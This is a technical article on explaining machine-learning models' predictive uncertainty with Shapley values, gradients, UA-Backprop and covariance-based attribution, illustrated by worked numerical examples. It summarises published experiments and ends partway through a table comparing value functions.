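# Explaining uncertainty, training-data influence and aggregate behaviour in machine-learning models

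## What can be explained besides a prediction

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input made up of features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure or the words of a film review, and returns a prediction. Training fits the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to a collection of examples. Large models have millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them why a particular input led to a particular output. Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to supply the reasons. Its most common product is a feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its contribution to some number.

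Explanation methods nearly always explain a model's prediction. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, observed that the vast majority of methods explain point predictions and that very little work had gone into explaining uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of how to measure uncertainty, still listed its explanation among the under-explored problems. A doctor using a diagnostic model may also want to know why the model is uncertain about a patient, which training records led it to behave as it did, and why it does worse at one hospital than at another. The methods that answer these questions are mostly adapted from those that explain predictions.

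### The shared scheme

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 explanation methods, including several of the most widely used, and found that all of them remove features and record what changes in the model. Three choices define each method: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it tracks, and how it summarises the effect. Because these choices are independent, Covert and colleagues could recombine them into more than 60 new methods for comparison. They point out that a method can track many kinds of model behaviour, since removal can explain "virtually any function" that tolerates missing inputs.

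In their framework the things removed are always features. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the idea to training examples and to a model's internal components, and argue that the three kinds of attribution use much the same techniques. That makes four choices in all:

1. the target quantity, which is the number to be accounted for;
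2. the contributors, among which the explanation divides that number;
3. a way of removing or changing a contributor;
4. a rule that condenses the resulting effects into an explanation.

| Question | Target quantity | Contributors | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this prediction? | Predicted value or probability | Features | Replace a feature's value |
| Why is the model uncertain here? | Variance or entropy of the prediction | Features or training examples | Replace a value, or remove an example |
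| Which data led to this behaviour? | Prediction or loss on one input | Training examples | Train without an example |
| Why does the model behave so on the whole? | An average over many inputs | Features or groups of inputs | Replace a feature throughout, or change the mix of groups |

"Loss" here means a number that states how wrong a prediction is, for instance the squared difference between the predicted and the true value.

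Zhang and colleagues also report an objection that the research areas have developed well separately and that each has its own natural comparisons. For example, scores for training examples are compared with other ways of selecting data. The objection has some merit, because a feature score describes what the finished model responds to, while a score for a training example describes what a different training run would have produced. The two scores can therefore mean different things even when they use the same formula.

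Removing a feature is awkward because most models need a value for every feature. Some methods substitute a zero or a grey pixel, others average the prediction over values from the rest of the data, and a few train a separate model for every subset of features. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, explain that when features depend on one another, replacing one on its own creates combinations absent from the training data, such as a three-year-old who weighs 90 kilograms. The explanation is then based on the model's behaviour on impossible inputs.

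A training example can be removed literally, by training the model again without it. The resulting change in the target quantity is the leave-one-out effect. If the loss on some test input is 0.40 for the original model and 0.46 for the model trained without example 17, the effect is 0.06, and example 17 was helping. An obvious drawback is that this method requires one training run for every example. Training also usually involves randomness, so part of the 0.06 may be the difference between any two runs. Duplicates are a further problem, because removing one of two copies of a record may change almost nothing, even when removing both would change a great deal.

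### Rules for summarising an effect

Features raise the same problem of overlap, so the choice of summarising rule matters. Suppose a model predicts flat prices and its average prediction is 200,000. For one flat, size alone moves the expected prediction to 240,000, location alone leaves it at 200,000, and the two together move it to 300,000. Removing one feature at a time from the full set gives size a score of 100,000 and location a score of 60,000. These add up to 160,000, although the flat's prediction is only 100,000 above the average. Starting with no features and adding each one separately gives scores of 40,000 and 0, which add up to too little.

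The Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games for dividing a joint payout among players, averages over all the orders in which the contributors can arrive. It needs a value function $u$, which gives every subset $S$ of the $d$ contributors a score. The share of contributor $i$ is

$$\phi_i(u)=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)\bigr],$$

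where $D$ is the full set and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For the flat there are two orders. Size adds 40,000 when it comes first and 100,000 when it comes second, so its share is 70,000, and location gets the average of 0 and 60,000, which is 30,000. The shares now add up to 100,000. This holds in general:

$$\sum_{i}\phi_i(u)=u(D)-u(\varnothing).$$

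Covert and colleagues explain that this property, called efficiency, distinguishes the Shapley value from rules that add or remove contributors one at a time. Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires evaluating every subset of contributors. With 40 features there are over a trillion subsets, so most methods sample them. When the contributors are training examples, an exact calculation would in principle require a new training run for each subset.

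A gradient gives the rate at which the target quantity changes when a contributor changes by a tiny amount. Gradients take little computation, since one backward pass through a neural network yields the rates for all features at once, but they describe the target quantity's behaviour only near the given input. A counterfactual explanation starts with a desired change in the target quantity and searches for a nearby input that produces it. An example is "With 15 more square metres, the predicted price would have passed 320,000."

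### A feature that the prediction ignores

An example from Watson and colleagues, small enough to check by hand, shows how much an explanation depends on the quantity being explained. Let $X$ and $Z$ be independent features, both uniform between 0 and 1, and let the outcome $Y$ be normal with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. The best prediction of the mean is then $x$.

For an input with $x=0.8$ and $z=0.9$, the prediction is 0.8. The average prediction is 0.5, so the attribution divides the difference of 0.3 between the two features. Learning $Z$ never changes the expected prediction, whether before or after learning $X$, so $X$ receives the whole 0.3 and $Z$ receives 0. An input with $x=0.8$ and $z=0.1$ gets the same prediction and the same attribution. But 95% of outcomes lie between about −1.0 and 2.6 for the first input, and between about 0.6 and 1.0 for the second. The attribution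 doesn't show this difference, which anyone acting on the prediction would want to know about.

The variance can also be the target of the explanation. Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean, and here it equals $z^2$, or 0.81 for the first input. The average of $z^2$ over all inputs is one third, so $Z$ receives 0.81 − 0.33 = 0.48 and $X$ receives 0. This reverses the earlier attribution, although the features and the Shapley formula are the same. Counterfactuals also depend on the target, since lowering the predicted mean requires a smaller $x$ and narrowing the spread requires a smaller $z$.

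The attributions also depend on how a feature is removed. The calculation above took the variance given all the features, $z^2$, and averaged it over the missing one. An alternative is to measure how uncertain $Y$ would be for somebody who knew only some of the features. Without $X$, the mean is also uncertain, which adds 1/12 to the variance. $Z$ still gets 0.48, but $X$ now gets −0.08, because learning $X$ removes that much uncertainty. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. Watson and colleagues draw the same distinction for value functions that use entropy.

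The example gives the true distribution, but real models must estimate it. Watson and colleagues therefore generated data with ten features, where the first five affected only the variance of the outcome and the other five affected only its mean. They fitted one model of boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) to the mean, using 2,000 examples, and a second to the logarithm of the squared errors, as a stand-in for the variance. On 1,000 test inputs, each model's Shapley values clustered around zero for the five features irrelevant to its target. This is encouraging, but the two sets of features were separate by design, and in real data one feature may well affect both mean and variance.

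A model's loss tends to be high where its uncertainty is high, but the loss can be calculated only once the true answer is known. Watson and colleagues give the example of online advertising, where somebody may see an advertisement today and buy next week. The model's uncertainty can be explained immediately, without waiting to see whether the person buys.

### Variance, entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

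For a classifier, which assigns probabilities $p_c$ to a fixed list of classes, the usual measure of predictive uncertainty is entropy,

$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c .$$

The entropy of a prediction is 0 bits when one class has probability 1, and 1 bit when two classes have probability one half each. High entropy can have two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For example, if identical-looking scans turn out malignant half the time, more scans of the same kind will not reduce the uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more data can reduce it.

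A single set of probabilities cannot separate the two, so the standard approach is to use an ensemble. This is a group of models trained separately, or several passes of one model with random parts switched off, and its disagreement serves as evidence of epistemic uncertainty. With $M$ members that predict $p^1,\dots,p^M$ and average to $\bar p$, the usual split is

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}-\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p^m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}=\underbrace{\text{disagreement}}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

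Suppose two models give "malignant" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each model is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the average of their entropies, which is the aleatoric part, is also 0.469 bits. The remaining 0.531 bits are epistemic. If both models had predicted 0.5, the total would again be 1 bit, but all of it would be aleatoric. Although the averaged prediction is the same in both cases, more training data may settle the first, while the second calls for a different test or a human decision. Gillis and Trappenberg add that labelling the inputs with the highest total entropy can waste effort on noisy ones. They also caution that the split is a modelling convention, and researchers dispute how well it separates the two sources.

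For numerical predictions, the variance splits in a similar way. If two models predict means of 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the aleatoric part is the average variance, which is 1. The epistemic part is the variance of the two means, which is 4, so the total variance is 5.

For classifiers, ordinary explanations of the predicted label can also explain uncertainty. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* (2022) uses them to find what lowers a model's confidence. Words that support the label explain the prediction, and words with negative scores explain the uncertainty. This can work because the probability of the predicted class also measures confidence, provided the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. A predicted mean, as in the example with $X$ and $Z$, contains no information about confidence.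 The method also cannot distinguish an averaged 0.5 that comes from disagreement from one that comes from noise.

### Explaining uncertainty and being uncertain about an explanation

*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) distinguishes "uncertainty explanation", which explains why a prediction is uncertain, from "explanation uncertainty", which is uncertainty about the explanation itself. The 0.48 that $Z$ received above is an uncertainty explanation. If the Shapley values were estimated from random samples of subsets and a second run gave $Z$ 0.41, the difference between the runs would be explanation uncertainty.

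An explanation can be uncertain even when the model it describes is not. LIME, a popular method, explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to predictions on randomly altered copies of the input. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites evidence that LIME's ranking of features can change with the random alterations and the number of copies. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the model being explained need not even be probabilistic. For example, a fixed rule that approves every loan below some limit has no uncertainty to explain, but a random explainer can still describe it differently on every run.

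In practice, uncertain predictions and unstable explanations may well occur together. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relies on strong correlations between a model's epistemic uncertainty and the stability and faithfulness of its explanations. If the same holds for explanations of uncertainty, they will be least stable on the inputs where people mainly ask for them. Molnar and colleagues complain that many methods give scores without error bars.

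## Attributing predictive variance to input features

When a model's uncertainty is expressed as a number, the most direct way to explain it is to measure how fast that number changes with each feature. *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) introduced the earliest method of this kind. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over each parameter instead of a single value, so repeated draws of the parameters act as an ensemble. The networks in this paper also take a random number as an extra input, to represent unmeasured influences on the outcome.

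For each test input, Depeweg and colleagues draw 200 sets of parameters and run the network 200 times with each set, varying only the random input. The standard deviation between the sets' average predictions is the epistemic uncertainty, $\sigma_{\text{epi}}$. The typical spread within a set is the aleatoric uncertainty, $\sigma_{\text{ale}}$. The epistemic score of feature $i$ is the average size of the gradient over $N$ test inputs,

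$$I_i^{\text{epi}}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\sigma_{\text{epi}}(x_n)}{\partial x_{n,i}}\right|,$$

and the aleatoric score has the same form with $\sigma_{\text{ale}}$. The result describes a whole test set, since the formula averages over inputs and ignores the direction of each change.

In a test on 500 artificial examples, the outcome was $7\sin(x_1)$ plus noise with standard deviation $3|\cos(x_2/2)|$. The scores attributed epistemic uncertainty mainly to $x_1$ and aleatoric uncertainty mainly to $x_2$, which agrees with how the data were made. Depeweg and colleagues recommend monitoring a feature with a high epistemic score so that it stays in the range where the model is confident. For them, a high aleatoric score suggests that the feature interacts with something unmeasured, and better measurements might help.

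In their ship propulsion data, the task was to predict the decay of a gas turbine's compressor, and two features, the temperature and pressure of the incoming air, had the same value in every record. The network had learned no effect of either on the prediction, but both had high epistemic scores because any departure from the constant value would make the network very uncertain. The high scores are a useful warning to whoever runs the turbine, but they do little to explain the uncertainty about any record in the data, since neither feature varies there.

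### Why a slope misleads

Depeweg and colleagues caution that their method considers each variable in isolation. There is also a problem with using slopes at all, which two tiny models are enough to show. Model A predicts $x_1+x_2$ and model B predicts $3x_1$. The variance of their two predictions is

$$s^2=\tfrac14(2x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

At the input $(1,1)$ the models predict 2 and 3, so the variance is 0.25, and its slope with respect to $x_1$ is 1. As $x_1$ decreases from 1 to 0, the variance falls to 0 at $x_1=0.5$ and then rises back to 0.25. Extrapolating linearly from the slope at $(1,1)$ would instead give a variance of −0.75 at $x_1=0$, which is impossible.

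At the input $(1,2)$ both models predict 3, so the variance is 0. Its slopes with respect to both features are also 0, so a gradient method would assign no importance to either feature. But the models agree only by coincidence, since model A gets its 3 from both features and model B gets it from $x_1$ alone. Setting $x_2$ to 0 would raise the variance to 1. A linear approximation fits the variance badly even when every model is linear, because variance is made of squares and products of the models' disagreements.

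### UA-Backprop

For images, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* that uncertainty values are often so small that their gradients nearly vanish before reaching the pixels, leaving scattered dots that are hard to interpret. Their method, UA-Backprop, passes shares of the total uncertainty backwards through the network so that the total is preserved.

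The method has three steps:

1. It divides the uncertainty among the classes. For total entropy, class $i$ receives $-\bar p_i\log\bar p_i$, its own term in the entropy of the averaged prediction. For aleatoric uncertainty it receives the average of the members' own terms, and for epistemic uncertainty the difference between the two.
2. Within each member of the ensemble, it passes every class's share on to the logits, which are the raw class scores $z_i$ that the network converts into probabilities. The fraction of class $j$'s share that goes to logit $i$ in member $m$ is

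$$c^{m}_{j\to i}=\frac{\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau\,p^m_j}\frac{\partial p^m_j}{\partial z^m_i}\right)}{\sum_k\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau\,p^m_j}\frac{\partial p^m_j}{\partial z^m_k}\right)},$$

where $\tau$ is a setting that controls how evenly the shares spread.

3. It uses an existing gradient method to find the pixels on which each logit depends, rescales that map to add up to 1, and multiplies it by the logit's share. Adding the maps over logits and averaging over members gives the final map.

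The two models that gave "malignant" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 had an epistemic uncertainty of 0.531 bits. Step 1 assigns half of this, about 0.266 bits, to each class. With $\tau=1$, step 2 then assigns about 0.18 bits to the first model's "malignant" logit and about 0.35 bits to its "benign" logit. These still add up to 0.531 bits, as will the pixels' attributions.

Wang and colleagues call this property completeness and present it as an advantage over raw gradients. It is convenient, but it is little evidence that the map is right, because the rescaling in steps 2 and 3 would make any set of shares add up. The pixel scores are also positive by design, so the method cannot show that part of an image makes the model more certain.

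The better evidence comes from a blurring test on four datasets of small images. Wang and colleagues blurred the pixels with the highest epistemic scores, up to 2% or 5% of the image, and recorded the largest drop in epistemic uncertainty. Averaged over datasets and both limits, the drop was 61% for UA-Backprop, 57% for FullGrad and 54% for raw gradients. UA-Backprop uses FullGrad in step 3, so the added steps through classes and logits gained about three percentage points. On handwritten digits, UA-Backprop did worse than FullGrad alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, another gradient method called Blur IG did much better than UA-Backprop, with a drop of 97% against 85% at the 5% limit.

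Wang and colleagues also retrained networks on 500 to 4,000 images, using the maps to emphasise certain regions. Average accuracy rose from 48.8% to 51.4%. Maps from the seven other methods also raised it, to between 49.3% and 50.7%, so much of the gain seems to come from using a map of this kind rather than this particular one.

### Adding a variance output

For noise in the data, there is a way to avoid ensembles altogether. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, add a second output to a network that predicts a number. The original output gives the mean $\hat\mu$ and the new one gives the variance $\hat\sigma^2$. Training minimises

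$$\sum_{n}\left(\log\hat\sigma^2_n+\frac{(y_n-\hat\mu_n)^2}{\hat\sigma^2_n}\right).$$

Predicting a larger variance reduces the penalty for errors in the second term but increases the first term, so the network does best by predicting a large variance only where errors tend to be large. Training on this formula from the start can be unstable, so Iversen and colleagues first train on squared error alone and then switch. Fine-tuning can therefore add a variance output to an existing network. Any ordinary explanation method can then be applied to the variance as it would be to a prediction.

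They tested this on artificial data with 75 features, of which 70 affected only the mean and 5 only the noise. They applied three explainers to the variance output. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back layer by layer and gives each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution.

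Averaged over the 200 most uncertain test inputs, the scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LRP all ranked the five noise features in the top five. CLUE, a counterfactual method that looks for a similar but less uncertain input, ranked four of them there. For 200 random inputs, SHAP and Integrated Gradients still ranked all five in the top five, while LRP ranked three there and CLUE none. The noise features were harder to identify for single inputs. With a complicated noise pattern, SHAP identified 75% of them on average, and Integrated Gradients and LRP about 40%.

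A reimplementation of Watson and colleagues' Shapley approach found none of the five in these averages, even though the original had separated mean from noise in its own ten-feature test. The comparison isn't quite fair to it, because it explained boosted trees while the others explained a neural network, and the trees may have failed to learn the noise.

When Iversen and colleagues added five noise features to real datasets, SHAP on the variance output again performed best, identifying between 80% and 94% of them. As in the artificial data, the noise features had no effect on the mean, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely in practice. The method also covers only aleatoric uncertainty. The variance output is trained to estimate how noisy the outcome is around inputs like those in the training data, and nothing in the training formula makes it rise for inputs unlike them.

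### The covariance method

Epistemic uncertainty usually comes from an ensemble, which brings back the squares and products. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, build their method around them. With $M$ members whose outputs are $y_1,\dots,y_M$, the variance is a weighted sum of products of outputs:

$$s^2=\frac1M\sum_m (y_m-\bar y)^2=\sum_{m,m'}b_{m,m'}\,y_m\,y_{m'},$$

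where $b_{m,m'}$ is $\frac1M-\frac1{M^2}$ when $m=m'$ and $-\frac1{M^2}$ otherwise. For two models that predict 2 and 3, this gives $\frac14(4+9)-\frac14(6+6)=0.25$, as before.

It is therefore enough to know how to attribute a product. Suppose an ordinary method has already divided each member's output among the features, so that $y_m=\sum_i r_{i,m}$. Multiplying two such sums gives

$$y_m\,y_{m'}=\sum_{i,j} r_{i,m}\,r_{j,m'},$$

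in which every term belongs to a pair of features. Bley and colleagues assign each term to its pair and put the weights back in. What comes out is the covariance, over members, of their ordinary attributions:

$$R_{ij}=\frac1M\sum_m (r_{i,m}-\bar r_i)(r_{j,m}-\bar r_j).$$

The method needs one ordinary explanation per ensemble member and a covariance calculation, so computation grows in proportion to ensemble size. Bley and colleagues call the method CovLRP when it uses LRP for the ordinary explanations.

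If each member's attribution adds up to its output, the entries of $R$ add up to the variance, a property called conservation. If every member gives a feature a score of zero, all entries involving that feature are zero. These two properties are the main justification given for dividing products this way.

Disagreement among the members' explanations accounts for the disagreement among their predictions, so explaining uncertainty is the same here as being uncertain about an explanation, though the two are normally different. This works only if the explanations differ because of the members and not because of randomness in the explainer.

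The choice of ordinary method also matters. LRP and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature by its gradient, always give a score of zero to a feature whose value is zero. After the usual standardisation, a feature at its average value is zero, so it receives none of the uncertainty. In one application, Bley and colleagues avoided this by feeding in several shifted copies of every feature, so that at least one was always non-zero.

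### One matrix, two summaries

A matrix with a row and a column for every feature is hard to read, so Bley and colleagues offer two ways to reduce it to one score per feature. One keeps the diagonal entries, $R_{ii}$, and discards the interactions. The other splits every interaction equally between its two features, which is equivalent to summing each row.

Models A and B show how far apart the two can be. At the input $(1,1)$, model A's prediction of 2 consists of contributions $(1,1)$, and model B's prediction of 3 consists of $(3,0)$. Feature 1 contributes 2 on average and feature 2 contributes 0.5. The covariance matrix is

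$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\-0.5&0.25\end{pmatrix},$$

and its four entries add up to 0.25, the variance. The diagonal gives the features scores of $(1,\,0.25)$. The row sums are $(0.5,\,-0.25)$, which add up to 0.25. Feature 2 is a source of uncertainty according to the diagonal, and according to the row sums it holds uncertainty back.

Both are correct. Feature 2's contribution differs between the models, and the diagonal measures that difference. But feature 2 contributes more in model A while feature 1 contributes less, so the two differences partly cancel, and the row sum includes the cancellation. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, the row sums are also the Shapley values. Feature 1 adds 1 to the variance when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, averaging 0.5. Feature 2 adds 0.25 when it is added first and subtracts 0.75 when it is added second, averaging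 −0.25.

The row sums also reintroduce a dependence on the variance's slope. Gradient × Input, applied directly to the variance, gives $(1,\,-0.5)$ here, exactly twice the row sums. So at $(1,2)$, where the models agreed by coincidence, both row sums are zero. The diagonal gives each feature a score of 1 there, which reveals the hidden disagreement, but these scores add up to 2 even though the variance is zero. Only the row sums satisfy conservation, and a single column of scores should be labelled with the summary that produced it.

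### Feature flipping

Bley and colleagues compared methods using feature flipping, which does not require knowing the true explanation. They replaced features one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked the ensemble's variance. If the scores are good, the variance should fall quickly, making the area under its curve small. They took the replacement values from a model of how the features vary together, to avoid impossible combinations.

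Bley and colleagues ran the benchmark on seven tabular datasets, with one ensemble of ten networks for each, and averaged the results over the 100 most uncertain test examples. They then repeated it with Monte Carlo dropout, which makes an ensemble out of one network by randomly switching off neurons.

| Method | Area, ten networks | Area, dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CovLRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
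| CovLRP, row sums | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP on the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Gradient × Input on the variance | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Gradient sensitivity | 0.482 | 0.510 |

Gradient sensitivity (here, the method of Depeweg and colleagues applied to single inputs) clearly performs worst. The covariance method's advantage over plain LRP is much smaller, at 0.019 for the ensembles of ten. It also isn't universal. On kin8nm, a robot-arm dataset, sampled Shapley values scored 0.357 and the diagonal 0.375.

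It is odd that the diagonal performs best, since it discards information. Bley and colleagues suggest that interactions are valid only close to the original input, and that flipping soon moves far from it. If so, the benchmark favours scores that remain valid under large changes, which may not be what someone needs when asking about one particular input. The row sums for Gradient × Input scored 0.343, almost the same as Gradient × Input on the variance itself. This is expected from the algebra above, because the two rankings differ only through the constants inside the networks.

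### Missing eyeglasses and a storm

Bley and colleagues also tested whether the diagonal scores could reveal gaps in training data. They removed every picture with eyeglasses from a set of celebrity photographs and trained an ensemble of five image networks to classify the rest as male or female. They then fine-tuned a copy of the ensemble on the removed pictures, and repeated the experiment with hats. After fine-tuning, test accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2% for eyeglasses and from 98.0% to 98.3% for hats. For the 100 test images whose uncertainty fell most, the original ensemble's scores were concentrated on the eyeglasses or the hat, and those scores shrank after fine-tuning.

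The location of the scores is good evidence for the method, because the experimenters knew which pictures were missing. The gain in accuracy doesn't support the method, since adding those pictures would have helped even without an explanation. Finding a gap that nobody had created on purpose would be harder and more useful.

In another application the interactions did matter. An ensemble trained on German electricity prices from 2019 was very uncertain during a storm in February 2020. CovLRP attributed much of this uncertainty to high renewable production at night, and to its interaction with low demand. Bley and colleagues therefore looked at demand minus renewable production, and found that over the whole month uncertainty was higher when this difference was low. They interpret this as an explanation of volatile prices. However, the networks may have disagreed only because such days were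 rare in 2019.

### Testing the attributions in 2026

These works used different tests to evaluate their methods. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) try to standardise the tests in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*. They varied the parts of the diagonal version of the covariance method. For the ensemble, they used either Monte Carlo dropout or dropconnect, which switches off random connections instead of neurons. For the ordinary explanations, they used LRP, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input, a sampled version of SHAP, or LIME. They ran the tests on Wine Quality, a tabular dataset with 11 features, and on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where a gradient-based version of SHAP replaced sampled SHAP and LIME. They split each dataset into five folds, trained a small network for each, and explained 100 test examples per fold.

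Their measures were these:

- **Feature flipping** is the test described above, with blurring for images.
- **Repeatability** compares the scores for one input over runs with different random seeds, by the direction of the score vectors (cosine similarity) and by the order of the features (rank correlation).
- **Input stability** is the largest relative change in the scores, compared with the change in the input, among slightly altered inputs with similar uncertainty.
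- **Complexity** is the entropy of the scores, which is low when a few features have most of the total.
- **Rank improvement** checks whether a feature rises in the ranking after the experimenters make its value strange. In the wine data they set it to four standard deviations above its mean, and in the images they inverted the colours of 25 patches.
- **Conveyance similarity** compares the scores with those that a linear approximation predicts from the random switching-off.

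The last two are meant to measure what Schiller and colleagues call conveyance, which is whether added uncertainty is reliably reflected in the scores of the features responsible. The results for Wine Quality with dropout were as follows.

| Measure | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × Input | Sampled SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping (lower is better) | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
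| Repeatability, direction | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Repeatability, order | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Input stability (lower is better) | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Complexity (lower is sparser) | 1.722 | 1.704 | 1.695 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
| Rank improvement | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Conveyance similarity, order | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

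The feature rankings from sampled SHAP and LIME are close to random from one run to the next. Across both dropout schemes, their rank repeatability is 0.005 to 0.13, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for LRP and the gradient methods. Schiller and colleagues expected this and included the two methods for that reason. Both explainers draw random samples, so their scores differ between ensemble members even where the members agree, and the covariance formula counts those differences as model uncertainty. This does not show that SHAP is unreliable in general, since it performed best when Iversen and colleagues applied it to a single variance output.

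Two other measures would have hidden the problem. The first is repeatability measured by the direction of the score vector, on which SHAP gets 0.964, nearly as good as the other methods. This is partly because SHAP's scores are nearly equal. Their average entropy, which measures complexity, is 2.378, and 11 equal scores would have an entropy of 2.398. Vectors of positive, nearly equal scores point in almost the same direction, even if the order of the scores changes. The second measure is input stability, on which SHAP does best, probably for the same reason.

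Rank improvement is the number of places a feature gains divided by its original rank. A rise from fourth to first scores 0.75, while a fall from first to fourth scores −3. Because of this imbalance, shuffling 11 features at random would give an average of about −0.65, so SHAP's −0.50 is roughly what a method with no signal would score. The strange features did rise in rank for LRP and the gradient methods on Wine Quality, as they should.

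On MNIST, however, the corrupted patches fell in rank on average under every method and both dropout schemes, with values from −0.14 to −0.44. Some of this may come from the same imbalance, since a few long falls can outweigh many rises. Schiller and colleagues suspect that inverting patches is a poor way to add uncertainty to an image. A simpler cause may be that inverting part of a white stroke turns it black, and if black pixels have the value zero, Gradient × Input must give them a score of zero. The result doesn't prove that the attributions are wrong, but nobody has shown that they can locate a known corruption in these images.

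The two conveyance measures barely correlate. On Wine Quality, the correlations between them lie between about −0.11 and 0.09 for every combination of methods. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the measures capture different aspects of conveyance, one based on prior beliefs about which features should cause uncertainty and the other on the mechanics of dropout. That may be so, but the correlations would also be near zero if one of the measures were mostly noise. On MNIST, rank improvement ordered the methods almost at random from one image to the next, which favours the noise explanation for that dataset.

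Dropconnect beat dropout on feature flipping in both datasets and on most comparisons of conveyance similarity. But to save computation, Schiller and colleagues used dropconnect only in the final layer, whereas they used dropout in all the linear layers. A linear approximation has less room for error when the randomness is only in the final layer, so the difference in results may have nothing to do with which scheme explains uncertainty better.

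The networks were small, with layers of 50 neurons, and Schiller and colleagues describe the experiments as illustrations of their framework, not as general findings. All the variants were versions of the covariance method, so the results don't show how it compares with UA-Backprop or a variance output. They also didn't test the explanations on users, which they leave to future work. It remains unknown whether doctors make better decisions when they see which features made a model uncertain than when they see only that it was uncertain.

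## Dividing entropy among features with Shapley values

UA-Backprop divides a classifier's entropy among pixels, but it needs the gradients of a neural network. Watson and colleagues divide entropy with Shapley values, which need no gradients and therefore work for any kind of model. They keep the Shapley formula but change the value function from the expected prediction to the entropy of the outcome, given the features in a subset $S$:

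$$v_H(S)=H(Y\mid x_S),$$

where $x_S$ stands for this input's values of the features in $S$. A negative share means that the feature reduces the uncertainty.

### Two coins

Let $X$ and $Z$ be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. If $Z$ is 1, the outcome $Y$ equals $X$. If $Z$ is 0, $Y$ is the result of a third fair flip, independent of both.

| What one knows | Chance that $Y=1$, for $x=1,z=1$ | Entropy in bits | Chance that $Y=1$, for $x=1,z=0$ | Entropy in bits |
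|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $X$ only | 0.75 | 0.811 | 0.75 | 0.811 |
| $Z$ only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

For the input $x=1,z=1$, learning $X$ first lowers the entropy by 0.189 bits, and learning $Z$ afterwards lowers it by the remaining 0.811. In the other order, learning $Z$ first leaves the entropy unchanged, and learning $X$ then lowers it by the whole bit. $X$'s share is therefore the average of −0.189 and −1, which is −0.594, and $Z$'s is the average of −0.811 and 0, which is −0.406. The two shares add up to the total change of −1 bit.

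For $x=1,z=0$ the entropy is 1 bit both before and after the features are known, but the shares are not zero. If $x=1$ is learned first, $Y=1$ becomes more likely and the entropy falls by 0.189 bits. Learning $z=0$ then shows that $x$ gives no information about $Y$ in this case, and the entropy rises by the same amount. In the other order, the entropy stays at 1 bit throughout. Averaging over the two orders gives $X$ a share of −0.094 and $Z$ a share of +0.094, so learning $z=0$ raises the entropy on average over the orders. A particular value of a feature can raise the entropy, even though learning the feature never does so on average over its possible values.

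### Comparing the value functions

Watson and colleagues compare entropy with two value functions from earlier work. Both use the KL divergence, which measures how badly a distribution $q$ describes outcomes that really follow $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} .$$

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The KL value function is $-\mathrm{KL}(p_x\Vert p_S)$, where $p_S$ is the distribution of $Y$ given the features in $S$ and $p_x$ is its distribution given all the features. The cross-entropy value function also subtracts $H(Y\mid x)$. This term is the same for every subset, so it cancels in differences between values, and the two functions give identical Shapley values. Information gain is $-v_H$, so its shares are the entropy shares with the sign reversed.

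| Value function | What it measures | What the shares add up to | $X$ and $Z$ at $x=1,z=1$ | $X$ and $Z$ at $x=1,z=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
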